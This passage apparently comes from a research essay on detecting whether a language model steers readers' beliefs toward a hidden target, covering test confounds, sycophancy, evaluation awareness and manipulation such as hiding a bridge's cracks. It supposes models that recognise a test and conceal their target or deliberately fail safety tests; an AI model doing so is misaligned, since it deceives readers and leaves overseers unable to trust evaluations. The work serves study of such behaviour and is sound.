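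A model with a target could also produce a zero slope if the target lies outside the range of beliefs tested. Suppose a model aims at 99 percent but can't write an essay that multiplies the odds by more than 6. The proposed readers start between 17 and 92 percent, and even the one at 92 would need a factor of 8.6. All of them would get an essay of the same maximum strength, so the slope would be zero and the test couldn't distinguish the model from an advocate. To find the target, the experimenter would need some readers who start above about 94 percent, where a weaker essay is enough to reach 99, but beliefs that extreme are hard to measure.

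Competing aims can also cancel out. Suppose a model closes half the log-odds gap between each reader's belief and 60 percent, but also adds half of the reader's starting log-odds, as the sycophant does. Together, the two tendencies multiply every reader's odds by 1.22, regardless of the starting belief. The experimenter could try removing the reason for flattery, for example by having readers say that they have already submitted a final rating.

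Irrelevant details can also distract a model. Arghal and colleagues put a useless key in some of their grids, and the agent picked it up in 17 percent of runs. When the agent made a wrong move, it went toward the key 75 percent of the time. An unrelated detail in a prompt could similarly make a language model compensate less for the reader's belief.

If the target varies with context, pooling the results can be misleading. A model might steer readers toward 40 percent in formal reports and 80 percent in casual conversations. If the experimenter tested only readers who started at 40 percent with reports and only readers who started at 80 percent with conversations, the model wouldn't push them in either direction. If every kind of reader appeared equally often in both contexts, the pooled results would show compensation toward 62 percent, which isn't the target in either context. The experimenter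 should test the full range of starting beliefs in each context and analyse the contexts separately.

Finally, the model might recognise the experiment and behave differently. Arghal and colleagues note that a system with misaligned goals could deliberately fail a safety test if failing served them. Prompts that state beliefs as exact percentages and keep returning to the same bridge are probably easy to recognise. *Lessons from a Chimp* describes a study in which researchers showed models transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation. A model that answers correctly might not consider the question unprompted, or change its behaviour if it did. The experimenter could compare the model's behaviour on the artificial prompts with its behaviour in ordinary conversations where readers mention similar beliefs.

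A negative result can be much weaker evidence if models might hide their targets. In the earlier example, a negative result from a test that found 80 percent of targets and gave false alarms 5 percent of the time could lower the probability that a model has a target from 10 percent to about 2 percent. If half of the models with a target would recognise the test and hide the target, the test would find only 40 percent of targets, and a negative result would lower the probability only to about 7 percent. Positive controls might not reveal this problem, because a model that the experimenter has told to steer has no reason to hide its steering.

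### Steering and manipulation

Steering readers toward a belief isn't necessarily manipulation, because good teachers also compensate for what each pupil already believes. A teacher might tell a pupil who thinks whales are fish that whales breathe air and feed their young on milk, and tell one who thinks sharks are mammals that sharks have gills. The teacher chooses these facts for their effect on the pupils' beliefs, and the aim is the teacher's own, so all four claims can be true of good teaching.

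To tell teaching from manipulation, the experimenter has to examine how the text persuades. In an example that Ward and colleagues adapt, a recommendation system earns the same reward by showing people what they like or by showing them something addictive, since they watch either way. Both policies serve the same goal, so identifying the goal doesn't show which policy the system follows. An experimenter could tell the policies apart by testing a viewer who isn't tempted by addictive content, because only the helpful policy keeps that viewer watching.

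In the bridge example, the experimenter could check the essays for false claims and important omissions, then give them to readers who know the target belief and have the full inspection documents. With these readers, an essay that relies on hiding the cracks should lose much of its persuasive effect, and more of it than an honest explanation would, though some readers will distrust anyone who admits to having a target.

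A chatbot can also manipulate readers without compensating. If it told every reader the same lie about the cracks, its slope would be zero, so a negative result wouldn't rule out manipulation.
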